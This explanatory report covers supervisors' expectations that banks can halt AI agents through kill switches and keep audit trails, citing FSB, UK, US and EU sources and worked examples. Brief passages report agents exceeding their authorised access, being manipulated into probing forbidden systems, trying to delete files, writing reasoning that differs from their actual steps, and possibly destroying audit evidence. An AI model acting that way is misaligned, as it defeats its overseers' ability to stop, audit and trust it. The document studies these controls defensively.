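# Kill switches and audit trails for AI agents: what supervisors expect of firms

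## AI agents, supervisors and the two controls

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Banks and other financial firms have started to give agents work that staff used to do, such as changing records, dealing with customers and, in a few cases, moving money. Supervisors are the public authorities that check how firms behave and can require them to change. Since 2025 they have been asking how a firm would stop an agent that goes wrong and how it would later establish what the agent did. The first question concerns a control called a kill switch, which is any mechanism that lets people halt or restrict an AI system. The second concerns an audit trail, a protected, time-ordered record from which a person can reconstruct an agent's actions and the authority for them.

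An AI agent combines a language model with software that can act. The model reads the task, chooses a tool (a database search, say, or a payment form), reads the result and chooses again, until it marks the task complete. Ordinary payment software, by contrast, follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, and a chatbot writes text that a person may or may not act on. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes agents as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and execute complex goals independently. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, singled out their ability to "autonomously chain together sequences of actions". Chaining also makes agents hard to control, because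 a mistake in one action becomes the input to the next, and no person has to check either.

### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its bills for office equipment. An invoice for £18,400 arrives by email. The agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the account number, checks the price against the contract, drafts a payment and sends it. The model chooses each step, but it can affect the bank only through tools, and each tool works only if the bank has given the agent permission to use it. The bank would stop the agent mostly by limiting or withdrawing those permissions.

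| What the agent does | How the bank can stop it there | What record the step can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the invoice | Send new invoices to staff instead | The invoice as it arrived, with sender and time |
| Looks up the contract | Withdraw access to the contract database | The search, and the version of the contract it returned |
| Drafts the payment | Hold the draft until a person consents | The draft, the source of the account number, the agent's instructions and the model version |
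| Sends the payment | Block the agent's access to the payment system | The payment order, the authority for it, and the system's confirmation |

An approval point is a step at which an agent must wait for a person's consent. The natural place for one is between the draft and the payment, because until the payment is sent, the bank can discard the agent's work with almost no loss. After that, recovering the money depends on the receiving bank and the account holder.

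Suppose the invoice is a forgery that carries the real supplier's name and a fraudster's account number. The agent finds a genuine contract with a matching price and pays. Every tool has worked as designed, and the bank may learn of the error only when the real supplier asks for its money.

An agent that can send that payment is ahead of most current practice. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the results. Of the 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. Some 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined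 rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. A firm can appear in several of these groups. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or executing trades. The two authorities present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and firms with a lot of AI to report were probably more likely to finish the long questionnaire.

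### What each control can and cannot do

A kill switch limits harm that is already in progress. How much it limits depends mostly on how quickly people notice and respond. If an agent makes wrong payments at a steady rate, the loss is roughly the number of payments per hour, times the average amount, times the hours until the payments stop. Those hours consist of the time it takes someone to notice the problem and the time it takes to stop the agent.

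Suppose an agent makes 30 wrong payments an hour, each worth £2,000. If staff need four hours to notice and ten minutes to stop it, 125 payments go out, worth £250,000. An instant switch would cut the loss only to £240,000, while noticing after two hours, with the same ten-minute switch, would cut it to £130,000. A firm that buys a better switch but doesn't improve its monitoring has therefore spent its money on the wrong control. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that answered the UK survey in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

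Agents make this worse because they act faster than the staff they replace. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the new risk comes primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace" (The Star, *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

A kill switch can stop an agent completely or only in part. A partial stop withdraws some of the agent's powers, or returns its work to people, while the rest of the service runs. The bank in the example could stop the agent from sending payments but let it keep reading invoices and preparing drafts, which staff would check and send themselves. A complete shutdown is simpler to order, but it leaves genuine suppliers unpaid. It can also leave work half done if the agent halts between two actions. For example, if the agent has sent a payment but not yet marked the invoice as settled, the person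 who takes over may pay the same bill again.

The audit trail is most useful after something has gone wrong. With a good one, the bank in the forgery case can see that the agent took the account number from the email and never compared it with the one in the contract. The bank can then search for other payments the agent made in the same way, explain the error to the supplier and the supervisor, and change the process so that account numbers come only from the contract. Without an audit trail, the bank would know little more than that the money went to the wrong place.

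The audit trail also has limits. It helps stop a payment only if a person or monitoring software reads it while the agent is working. It also contains only what the firm decided beforehand to record, and that decision matters more with agents than with ordinary software. According to an FCA review of AI in retail financial services, summarised in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, models may give different answers to similar questions, which makes it difficult to reconstruct what happened and why. A bank therefore cannot rely on rerunning an agent to find out what it did, and needs to have kept what the agent read and produced at the time. Even then, the record is better evidence of the order of events than of the reasons for them.

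Neither control prevents the first error, though payment caps, narrower permissions and approval points can. Breeden thinks that relying on a human for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". This seems right, since much of an agent's value lies in the actions nobody has to check, so some errors will get through. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, says that recent incidents have further illustrated how hard it is to align and control individual agents and groups of agents working together.

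### How a supervisor works

A supervisor has a continuing relationship with the firms it oversees and can raise a weakness before anyone has lost money, whereas a court deals with a breach after it has happened. A bank's supervisor is typically a central bank or a specialised regulator. Its main tool is the examination, a periodic inspection that some countries call a review. General AI supervisors, such as the EU AI Office or a data protection authority, oversee AI across many sectors and have no specific responsibility for banking.

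Pressure from a supervisor can rise through several stages:

1. An informal question. An examiner asks which agents a bank runs, what they may do and who can stop them. By June 2026 banking regulators were asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).
2. An examination finding. The examiner puts a weakness in writing, and the bank has to respond, usually with a plan and a date. "Nobody on the night shift can stop the payments agent" would be a finding.
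3. Published guidance. The supervisor tells all firms at once what it looks for. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a web page from November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms.
4. A binding rule. A formal rule is a requirement in law or regulation whose breach is punishable in itself.
5. A penalty, such as a fine or a restriction on the firm's business.

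Questions, findings and guidance all convey supervisory expectations, which are what a supervisor looks for but are not binding rules. A firm can face a penalty over an agent before any rule mentions agents, because general rules already cover what the agent does. The Star reports Rusu as saying that the FCA would rely on two of these: the senior managers regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of a firm, and the consumer duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. Blaming the agent is no defence under either regime. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes the November page as a reminder that when a firm uses agents, its obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go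 beyond providing information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

### Why an expectation moves a firm

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks in the United States, issued a non-binding framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. For AI, the document uses the US administration's term, "super intelligence". The framework is a resource for examiners only, sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Yet banks typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

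Banks have good reason to read the examiner's framework, because the examiner will come back and the framework shows roughly what the questions will be. The OCC tells examiners that a bank's controls could become more intensive as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank that lets an agent send large payments and has no tested way to stop it will probably be asked about that. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have disclosed more. Their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

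A supervisor also decides on things a bank wants, such as permission to enter a new line of business, and a poor record on controls can count against an application. An expectation is often the supervisor's interpretation of a general duty that already binds the firm. If the firm ignores the expectation and an agent causes a loss, the firm has to explain why it did not follow published advice on how to meet that duty. Where senior managers are personally accountable, as in the UK, a specific manager has to give that explanation.

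Supervisory pressure is weaker in some places than in others. The FSB does not supervise firms, and it presents its sound practices as options from which financial institutions can choose. In the United States, recent federal policies have made it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap these policies. A bank can more easily put off an examiner's question when the examiner can no longer easily turn it into a finding. Some supervisors also lack expertise. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, cite a December 2025 study of 148 supervisors around the world in which 54% reported insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. An examiner who cannot judge whether a kill switch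 works will have to accept the firm's diagram of it.

### Three meanings of "kill switch"

In public debate, "kill switch" refers to three quite different powers. The main subject here is a firm's power to stop its own agent. The bank in the invoice example decides when to use this power, bears the cost of using it, and can show an examiner whether it works.

An authority might also order a halt across a whole market. Breeden raised the possibility of a safeguard, modelled on exchanges' existing circuit breakers, that would curb or suspend all trading if faulty AI models caused prices to collapse. It would also affect firms whose agents were working properly, and no single firm could build it.

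The remaining power is that of a provider (the company that develops an AI system or model) or a government to cut off access to a model altogether. To the deployer, the firm that uses the model in its own business, this would look like an outage, and it could hit many firms on the same day. Politicians do not always make clear which power they mean. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has said that a new state AI compliance office could explore a kill switch, according to a photo caption in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), but this could mean a switch held by a firm, a market authority or a model's developer. The bank can use its own kill switch to take the payments power away from one agent and keep the rest running. If it lost the underlying model, every agent built on that model would stop, and staff would have to pay the invoices by hand.

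## How supervisors have questioned firms

In June 2026 Reuters reported that two US bank supervisors, the OCC and the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), had begun asking about AI in routine examinations. They asked banks to map out their use of AI in lending, in checks on who their customers are, and in sanctions screening (comparing customers and payments with lists of people and organisations that a bank may not deal with). They also asked whether banks had kill switches to shut systems down, and who had the authority to intervene. The Daily Record carries the full article as *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

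The account comes from three people whom Reuters did not name because the discussions are private. The OCC did not respond to Reuters, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment. All three sources mentioned kill switches and the authority to intervene, so these are among the better-supported details. Only one said that AI comes up in every bank examination. Regulators question banks both in writing and in conversation, and the sources described the regulators as "not yet being prescriptive". An examiner may therefore ask whether a bank can stop a system but not specify how fast it must stop or who must control the switch.

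Reuters did not quote any of the questions word for word, so it is harder to prepare an answer. The article describes kill switches as a way for firms to shut down systems, which sounds like a complete shutdown. A bank that relies on partial stops should probably be ready to explain why and to show that it can also shut the agent down completely.

The June questions were about AI in general, so they apply to a model that scores loan applications as well as to an agent. But according to the sources, the supervisors' central concern was that systems might exceed what they are meant to do or access, which applies especially to agents. Examiners were probing whether AI tools could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. If a bank denies an agent access to customers' employment records but lets it read their transactions, the agent could still infer from a missing salary payment that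 a customer has lost their job. Access permissions alone would not prevent this, so the bank would also have to limit what the agent may do with the data it reads.

Examiners were asking these questions before they had guidance on agents. The OCC's model risk guidance, revised in April, excludes agents, and the OCC (2026) announced plans for a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In the meantime, the agencies relied on existing frameworks for models, vendors and consumer protection. Reuters' sources also gave a reason not to rush formal guidance, which could soon be out of date because AI was advancing much faster than supervisors usually learn and write rules. But in May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said, "We should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future."

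### From AI in general to autonomous systems

By October the questions were more directly about agents. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters article citing six unnamed people, reports that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced models. They wanted to know whether banks deploy technology developed in China, whether they use agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026), a short item published the same day by the Chinese financial news site 中财网, identifies the three as the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits.

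The question about cyber defence is difficult because both running the agent and stopping it carry risks. An agent that defends a network needs permission to cut off computers and lock accounts, and is useful mainly because it can do so faster than staff. If it malfunctions, it can lock customers out of their accounts, but if the bank stops it during a real attack, the attacker meets less resistance. A bank that uses such an agent therefore needs a backup to take over when the agent halts, and a person on duty who can tell a malfunction from an attack.

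Anand and colleagues linked the regulators' interest to fears that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine financial stability, and described two recent incidents. In the first, the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. In the second, OpenAI's own agents were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A kill switch could help a bank if its own agent malfunctioned, as in the second incident, but it would not stop an attacker's agent, because the bank does not control that agent's permissions.

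US state regulators are easier to prepare for because their umbrella group has published the questions its examiners may use, as Pape reported in September. In November, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026), state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision for banks and other financial companies and telling them how they were expected to document their use of it. Federal questions may become more uniform too. In November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers agents as well as other AI, as Jaeger reported in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (2026).

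### In Europe, attacks come first

In mid-2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the largest banks in the euro area, which it supervises, and gave them until the end of October to submit a "comprehensive action plan" on AI-related cyberattacks, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, asked banks to focus in the short term on fixing software vulnerabilities faster, improving monitoring and detection, and checking whether their management of outside suppliers was still good enough. For the longer term, she suggested replacing or updating old technology and strengthening crisis management.

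The letter deals mainly with attackers who use AI, and much less with the agents a bank runs itself. A bank could write an excellent plan in response and still have no way to stop its own payments agent. But some of the work also applies to the bank's agents. Monitoring that detects an intruder downloading thousands of customer records could also detect an agent doing the same, unless the bank has exempted its agents as trusted software.

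The ECB set a deadline because there is now less time to defend against attacks. According to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, while experts used to need days or weeks. Pinsent Masons also describes a joint statement by the EU's three financial authorities, for banking, insurance and markets. The statement adds no new requirements for firms, but the authorities have begun asking some of the technology companies that banks depend on most how they identify and manage the new risks. In the US accounts, supervisors instead ask the banks about their suppliers.

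Three people told Anand and colleagues that by October the ECB and the Bank of England were also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. A senior executive at a large European bank was worried about major damage to banks and markets within six months. Recovery plans deal mainly with cyberattacks, but they also affect how readily a bank will use a kill switch, because staff will hesitate to stop an agent if nothing can take over its work.

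The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, has been meeting national authorities to ensure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wants people to check the work at numerous points along a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. In the invoice example, a person who saw only the final draft would find a genuine supplier and a matching price, but someone who checked where the account number came from could have caught the fraud. The EBA's pressure on banks is indirect, because the national authorities have to take the matter up with them.

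Banks' current use of AI may explain why supervisors have asked about attacks first. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said most current uses of AI in finance involve limited autonomy, while agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. If that continues, European supervisors will have more reason to ask how a bank would stop its own agents.

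In the UK, the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms many of their questions about agents in their 2026 survey. A survey shows how common a practice is, but it doesn't lead to findings against individual banks the way an examination can.

### More about stopping than about records

The reported questions fall into six subjects.

| Subject | What supervisors have asked, in paraphrase | Where the question appears |
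|---|---|---|
| Use | Where does the bank use AI in lending, customer checks and sanctions screening? Does it use Chinese-developed technology, or agents in cyber defence? | The Daily Record; Anand and colleagues |
| Data access | Can a tool reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits? How does the bank protect client data? | The Daily Record |
| Stopping | Can the bank shut a system down, and do it quickly? Who has the authority? | The Daily Record; 中财网 |
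| Records | Can the bank effectively audit the trail of an AI system's decisions? | 中财网 |
| People | Who oversees the system, and how does the bank monitor and approve what it does? | The Daily Record; 中财网 |
| Vendors | Do vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards? Can the bank leave a vendor after a safety breach? | The Daily Record |

The evidence that supervisors have asked firms about kill switches is much stronger than the evidence that they have asked about audit trails. Three people told Reuters about kill switches in June, and the October accounts are consistent with this. Only 中财网 mentions a question about auditing decisions. Its item is a few paragraphs long, has no byline and cites unnamed insiders. It closely follows the Reuters article of the same day, so the question about audits may be a paraphrase of the broader one about controlling autonomous systems,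 not separate reporting.

Several other requests resemble questions about audit trails but serve different purposes. The US state regulators' expectations concern how a bank documents its use of AI. A bank could meet them with a list of its systems and their purposes, which would not show what any one system did at a given time. Merkeviciute wants banks to be able to explain how AI reaches its outcomes. An explanation of how an agent generally chooses an account number is useful, but it does not establish which number the agent chose for a particular invoice or who authorised the payment. The EU authorities' joint statement suggests comprehensive logging, but mainly to detect attacks.

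There is little evidence that US examiners are asking for audit trails of agents' decisions, and anyone who tells a board that they are should know this. Examiners may still care about records. Banks already have to keep records of payments and credit decisions, so an examiner may see little need for a special question about AI. Reporters may also have chosen what to print partly because "kill switch" makes a better headline than "audit trail". And an examiner who asks who may intervene could next ask for an example. A bank that stopped an agent in March would need a record to show who stopped it, when, and what the agent had already done, so it makes sense for banks to prepare for both questions.

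### When the agent belongs to the customer

In late 2026 regulators also turned to agents that banks do not run. From 24 November, Wells Fargo's online banking terms made customers responsible for mistakes by outside AI agents they let into their accounts (Colliander, *Bankerna*, 2026). Several of the largest US banks had tightened their terms within a short time, while building their own AI assistants. Major banks were warning customers that they could bear the cost of an agent's mistakes (Michelle, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, 2026).

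On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) said regulators were reportedly examining banks' liability policies for AI agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) identified California as one of those regulators. The state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who give agents access to their accounts.

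These reports are about who pays for a mistake. They are not evidence that regulators have asked for a kill switch or an audit trail, but the question of who pays affects both controls. A bank cannot shut down an agent that its customer runs. It can only refuse the agent's instructions or cut off its access to the account, and to do either it must first recognise that an agent is acting.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay a $60 phone bill and the agent pays $600. The bank's records show a valid login and an instruction to pay $600. Only the customer or the agent's provider has a record of the instruction to pay $60. If a login looks the same whether a person or an agent uses it, the bank may not even be able to show that its terms on agents apply. A bank that wants to hold customers responsible for their agents therefore has its own reason to record which instructions came from agents.

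### General AI supervisors have questioned developers

Outside banking, supervisors have most forcefully questioned the companies that develop AI models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across much of the economy. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

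A company has far less room to delay answering a subpoena, which is a legal order, than an examiner's informal question. The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it did not need a new law on AI. Its demands concern providers, however, and a deployer can learn little from them about what it should be able to show. The law also excludes banks from this power, which does cover many other firms that could deploy agents, such as retailers. The investigation could still affect a bank indirectly. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to significant changes in how its models are designed, and a bank whose agents run on those models would then have to test them again.

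Few, if any, data protection or AI authorities appear to have publicly opened an inquiry into a firm because of the agents it deploys. A bank can expect its supervisor to ask about its agents at the next examination, but a retailer or software company with a similar agent usually has no such examination and may not hear from an authority until a customer complains or an incident becomes public.

### How ready bankers think they are

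Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals for an index covering the first half of 2026. It asked them which area of AI-related risk their bank was least prepared for. Of the respondents, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Together these make up the 72% in American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

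The survey does not show that 72% of banks lack kill switches, because the 38% of respondents who chose reporting named a different weakness and did not say whether their banks can stop an AI system.

The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34%, because the question asked people to pick their bank's weakest area, which need not be a missing one. A bank that tests its kill switch every year might still name it as the weakest part of an excellent programme, and would count towards the 34%. A bank with no kill switch might name reporting instead because it is more worried about that, and would not be counted.

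The respondents were also individuals, so several may work for the same large bank, and some may know little about how its technology staff would stop a system. The question covered AI models of all kinds, so someone at a bank that runs no agents could have answered it too. American Banker opens with the more careful claim that over a third of US bankers cannot say with confidence that they have kill switches. This still overstates the finding, because the question was about relative preparedness, not whether a switch exists.

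The survey is better evidence of where bankers see their weaknesses. Nearly three-quarters chose one of two areas that matter mostly after something has gone wrong, which suggests that banks have put more work into approving AI than into dealing with its failures. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, similarly concluded that banks are expanding their use of AI much faster than they are building the governance and incident response for it.

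Of the respondents, 33% said agents without enough human control pose the greatest risk in lending and underwriting, and 30% said collections and recovery, which means pursuing customers who have fallen behind on their debts. Examiners asked about lending and other higher-risk areas in June, but Reuters did not include collections in its examples. Duffus told American Banker that collections has fewer consumer protections than lending and that its customers are already in distress. Examiners should probably ask about agents in collections if they have not already done so.

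Duffus also said that regulators have told every bank to appoint a person who is responsible for each AI model and able to stop or redirect it. That is a firmer requirement than any in the Reuters accounts, and American Banker cites no document for it. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former technology executive at Bank of America, put more emphasis on testing. Chabria said that a kill switch a bank has not tested in production "isn't a control", and that the bank also needs to decide in advance who may use it, what should trigger it and what will take over the work. A more useful survey would ask each bank which of its AI systems it has stopped in a test, and how long that took.

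## Which controls financial guidance names

Supervisors have reportedly asked firms mostly about kill switches and hardly at all about audit trails. Published guidance covers both, most fully in the FSB's sound practices. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026, took comments until 22 July and issued the final version on 15 October. The practices apply to all kinds of AI, but the draft includes a long list of controls specifically for agents.

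### A menu, not a standard

The FSB calls its 12 practices a "menu" and says it does not intend them as an international standard. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and the other eight concern individual systems, from the first risk assessment to the management of outside suppliers. A firm can adapt a practice or leave it out, depending on the firm's size and how much harm the AI system could do. A firm that follows all 12 must still comply with local law.

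The final version has the same status. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary and flexible, and Hodge's *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices' for FS firms’ AI* (2026) presents them as practices for firms to consider.

A bank without a kill switch therefore breaks no FSB rule, but its supervisor may ask why it has none. In its guide to the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden predicts that the practices will probably influence how supervisors work. An overlap in personnel supports this. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also chairs the FSB's committee on supervisory cooperation, and GFMA (2026), a trade body for firms in global financial markets, addressed its comments on the draft to her.

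### The kill switch as one form of oversight

The FSB's draft defines kill switches broadly, ranging from complete shutdown, which firms can use to disable algorithmic trading, to "graduated degradation", in which work passes from the system to people. The bank in the invoice example could do this by first requiring approval for every payment, then blocking the agent's access to the payment system, and finally sending all new invoices to staff. A bank that relies on partial stops can cite this definition if an examiner seems to be considering only complete shutdown.

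The definition is part of a list of six common forms of human oversight, from which firms select what suits each system:

- A person approves every decision.
- A person steps in only occasionally, or when something looks wrong.
- AI tools watch the system and alert people to problems.
- Senior people decide how much autonomy the system has and set its limits.
- People can halt or restrict the system with a kill switch.
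- Customers can appeal against what the system decides.

Because firms choose from the list, a firm could follow the draft without having a kill switch. That would be hard to defend for an agent that sends payments. The FSB considers oversight effective only if people have enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and each of these can be missing. A night-shift manager may have the authority to stop the payments agent but no button that does it. Another manager may hesitate to stop it because the bank measures staff on how many suppliers they pay on time.

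The draft leaves the hardest details to the firm. It does not set a maximum time for stopping an agent, specify who should hold the switch, or include a test of the switch. It recommends red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an agent break its limits, but a bank could do this without checking that it can shut the agent down.

The FSB also suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. Suppose the bank compares every payment draft with the contract. It could decide in advance that if 2% of an hour's drafts fail the check, a person must approve each payment, and that if 10% fail, the agent loses access to the payment system. Staff would then not have to judge how serious an incident is while it is happening. The FSB gives no figures, so the bank would have to choose its own and be ready to justify them.

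A kill switch may still come too late. The FSB warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them, and that some actions are difficult or impossible to reverse. It also warns that people cannot practically watch every decision as firms use more agents. Part of its answer is to let AI do some of the monitoring, while the firm and its staff remain accountable. AI monitoring is probably unavoidable for a bank with many agents, but the monitor can fail too. If it runs on the same model as the agent, a forged invoice that fools the agent may also fool the monitor.

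### Limits that apply before anyone intervenes

Most of the draft's controls for agents take effect before anyone uses a kill switch. The FSB suggests that firms give each agent its own identifier and document it. If five agents share one login, the bank cannot block a faulty one without blocking the other four, and its records will not show which of them sent a payment.

The FSB also suggests defining which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval, and giving agents only the permissions their task requires. Firms should judge an agent's risk by what it can access as well as by how important its task is. The draft gives the example of an agent with a minor task but access to sensitive data or important systems. If an agent that only files invoices can also open the customer database, the bank needs to be able to stop it quickly.

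The draft is most specific about agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It lists three ways to limit them:

1. A person approves any transaction above a certain value, or two people authorise it.
2. The agent has no direct access to payment systems, so a person has to carry out the payment.
3. The firm keeps audit trails of the agent's transactions, which let it find and correct errors afterwards.

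A value threshold is easy to explain to a board, but it can let many wrong payments through. If the bank required two people to authorise any payment above £10,000, the forged invoice would reach them, but they might well approve it because it matches a genuine contract. An agent that made 30 wrong payments an hour, each worth £2,000, would never need their approval.

A cap on the total would limit the loss. If the agent needed approval to pay out more than £20,000 a day, the same run of errors would end after ten payments, or 20 minutes. The draft does not mention such a cap, but a bank should probably add one, set high enough to cover an ordinary day's invoices.

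Keeping the agent away from the payment system is the strongest of these limits, but it loses much of the speed that made the agent attractive. One of the draft's illustrative firms goes further and bars its agent from all financial transactions until it has tested the agent more, including by trying to persuade it to exceed its limits. Meanwhile, staff review a sample of the agent's work. Sampling finds common mistakes but often misses rare ones, since a reviewer who checks one payment in 20 has a 5% chance of seeing any particular forgery.

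Approval works better in another of the draft's cases. A large international bank built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB gives it part of the credit for a fall of more than a fifth in fraud losses during the first six months of financial year 2026, although the case study does not separate the agent's effect from the effect of the bank's other measures.

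Human approval is practical for the fraud agent because analysts review each rule once and the bank then applies it to a huge number of payments. An agent that pays invoices makes a new decision for each invoice, so a person who approved every one would do nearly as much checking as before. Firms should therefore be careful about citing the fraud agent as evidence that human approval works for agents in general.

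### What the records should contain

The draft's advice on transactions mentions audit trails briefly without defining them. The FSB gives more detail in a separate recommendation that firms monitor and document how an agent works, including its key intermediate steps. The record may include the agent's reasoning for each decision it made on its own, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome, including how the agent interpreted success.

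In the forgery case, a record of transactions would show only a normal-looking payment. The record of steps would show where the account number came from, and the record of the outcome might show that the agent marked the task complete as soon as the payment system accepted the order. The bank would then know that it had to change both where the agent gets account numbers and what it treats as a successful payment.

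The FSB also wants firms to use these records while the agent is running. It highlights the pattern of tools and data an agent uses, because an agent that starts querying databases it does not need, or opening more customer records than its task requires, may be exceeding its role. Such records can also make it easier to use a kill switch, override an agent or handle a customer's appeal. A firm that designs its audit trail only for investigators, with files that nobody can search until the next day, would lose this benefit.

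For generative AI and agents, the FSB suggests additional logging where appropriate. A firm might keep each version of the instructions it gives a model, so that it can return to an earlier one, along with the model's settings and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The draft also gives a good reason to be cautious about the chain of thought. In one of its examples, an insurer takes account of recent research showing that a model may describe one set of steps while actually using another. Written reasoning can help an investigator decide where to look, but a record of which tool the agent called, and with what data, is stronger evidence.

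Some large banks keep a central inventory of their AI systems. For agents, they have added identifiers, the tools each agent can access, its components and its guardrails. A few of the more advanced firms also certify agents by reviewing them, approving them for defined uses and recording those limits in the inventory. Other banks that use less AI keep their inventory in a spreadsheet.

An inventory can show an investigator what an agent was allowed to do. The bank should keep old entries as well as current permissions, because otherwise it may be unable to establish whether a payment in March was within the agent's authority at the time.

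The FSB's draft sets no period for keeping an agent's records and no standard for protecting them from alteration. Two banks could both tell an examiner that they follow its advice on audit trails, even if one kept protected records for seven years and the other kept an editable file for 30 days.

### What changed in October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

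The draft already recommended approval for high-risk actions and large transactions. The emphasis on triggers means a firm must decide beforehand which events count as risky. For the invoice agent, the bank could require approval whenever an account number differs from the one in the contract. This would catch the forgery whatever the amount, and most genuine invoices would go through without delay. It would also use human approval more selectively. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials at the Bank of England and the FSB had questioned that control in May.

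The FSB also dropped its June draft's suggestion that, as firms use more agents, they adapt their human resources controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version instead advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees is a useful reminder to give each agent an identity, a manager and limited access, and to remove that access when the agent is no longer in use. But it could mislead a firm about how to stop an agent. A manager can usually just tell an employee to stop. With an agent, the firm should use separate software to cut off its tools rather than depend on an instruction that the model has to interpret.

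According to DIGIT, the final report includes a case study that was not in the June draft. A large life insurer tested its agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. If an agent can delete files, the firm has to store its audit trail where the agent cannot reach it, or the agent may delete the evidence of a serious incident.

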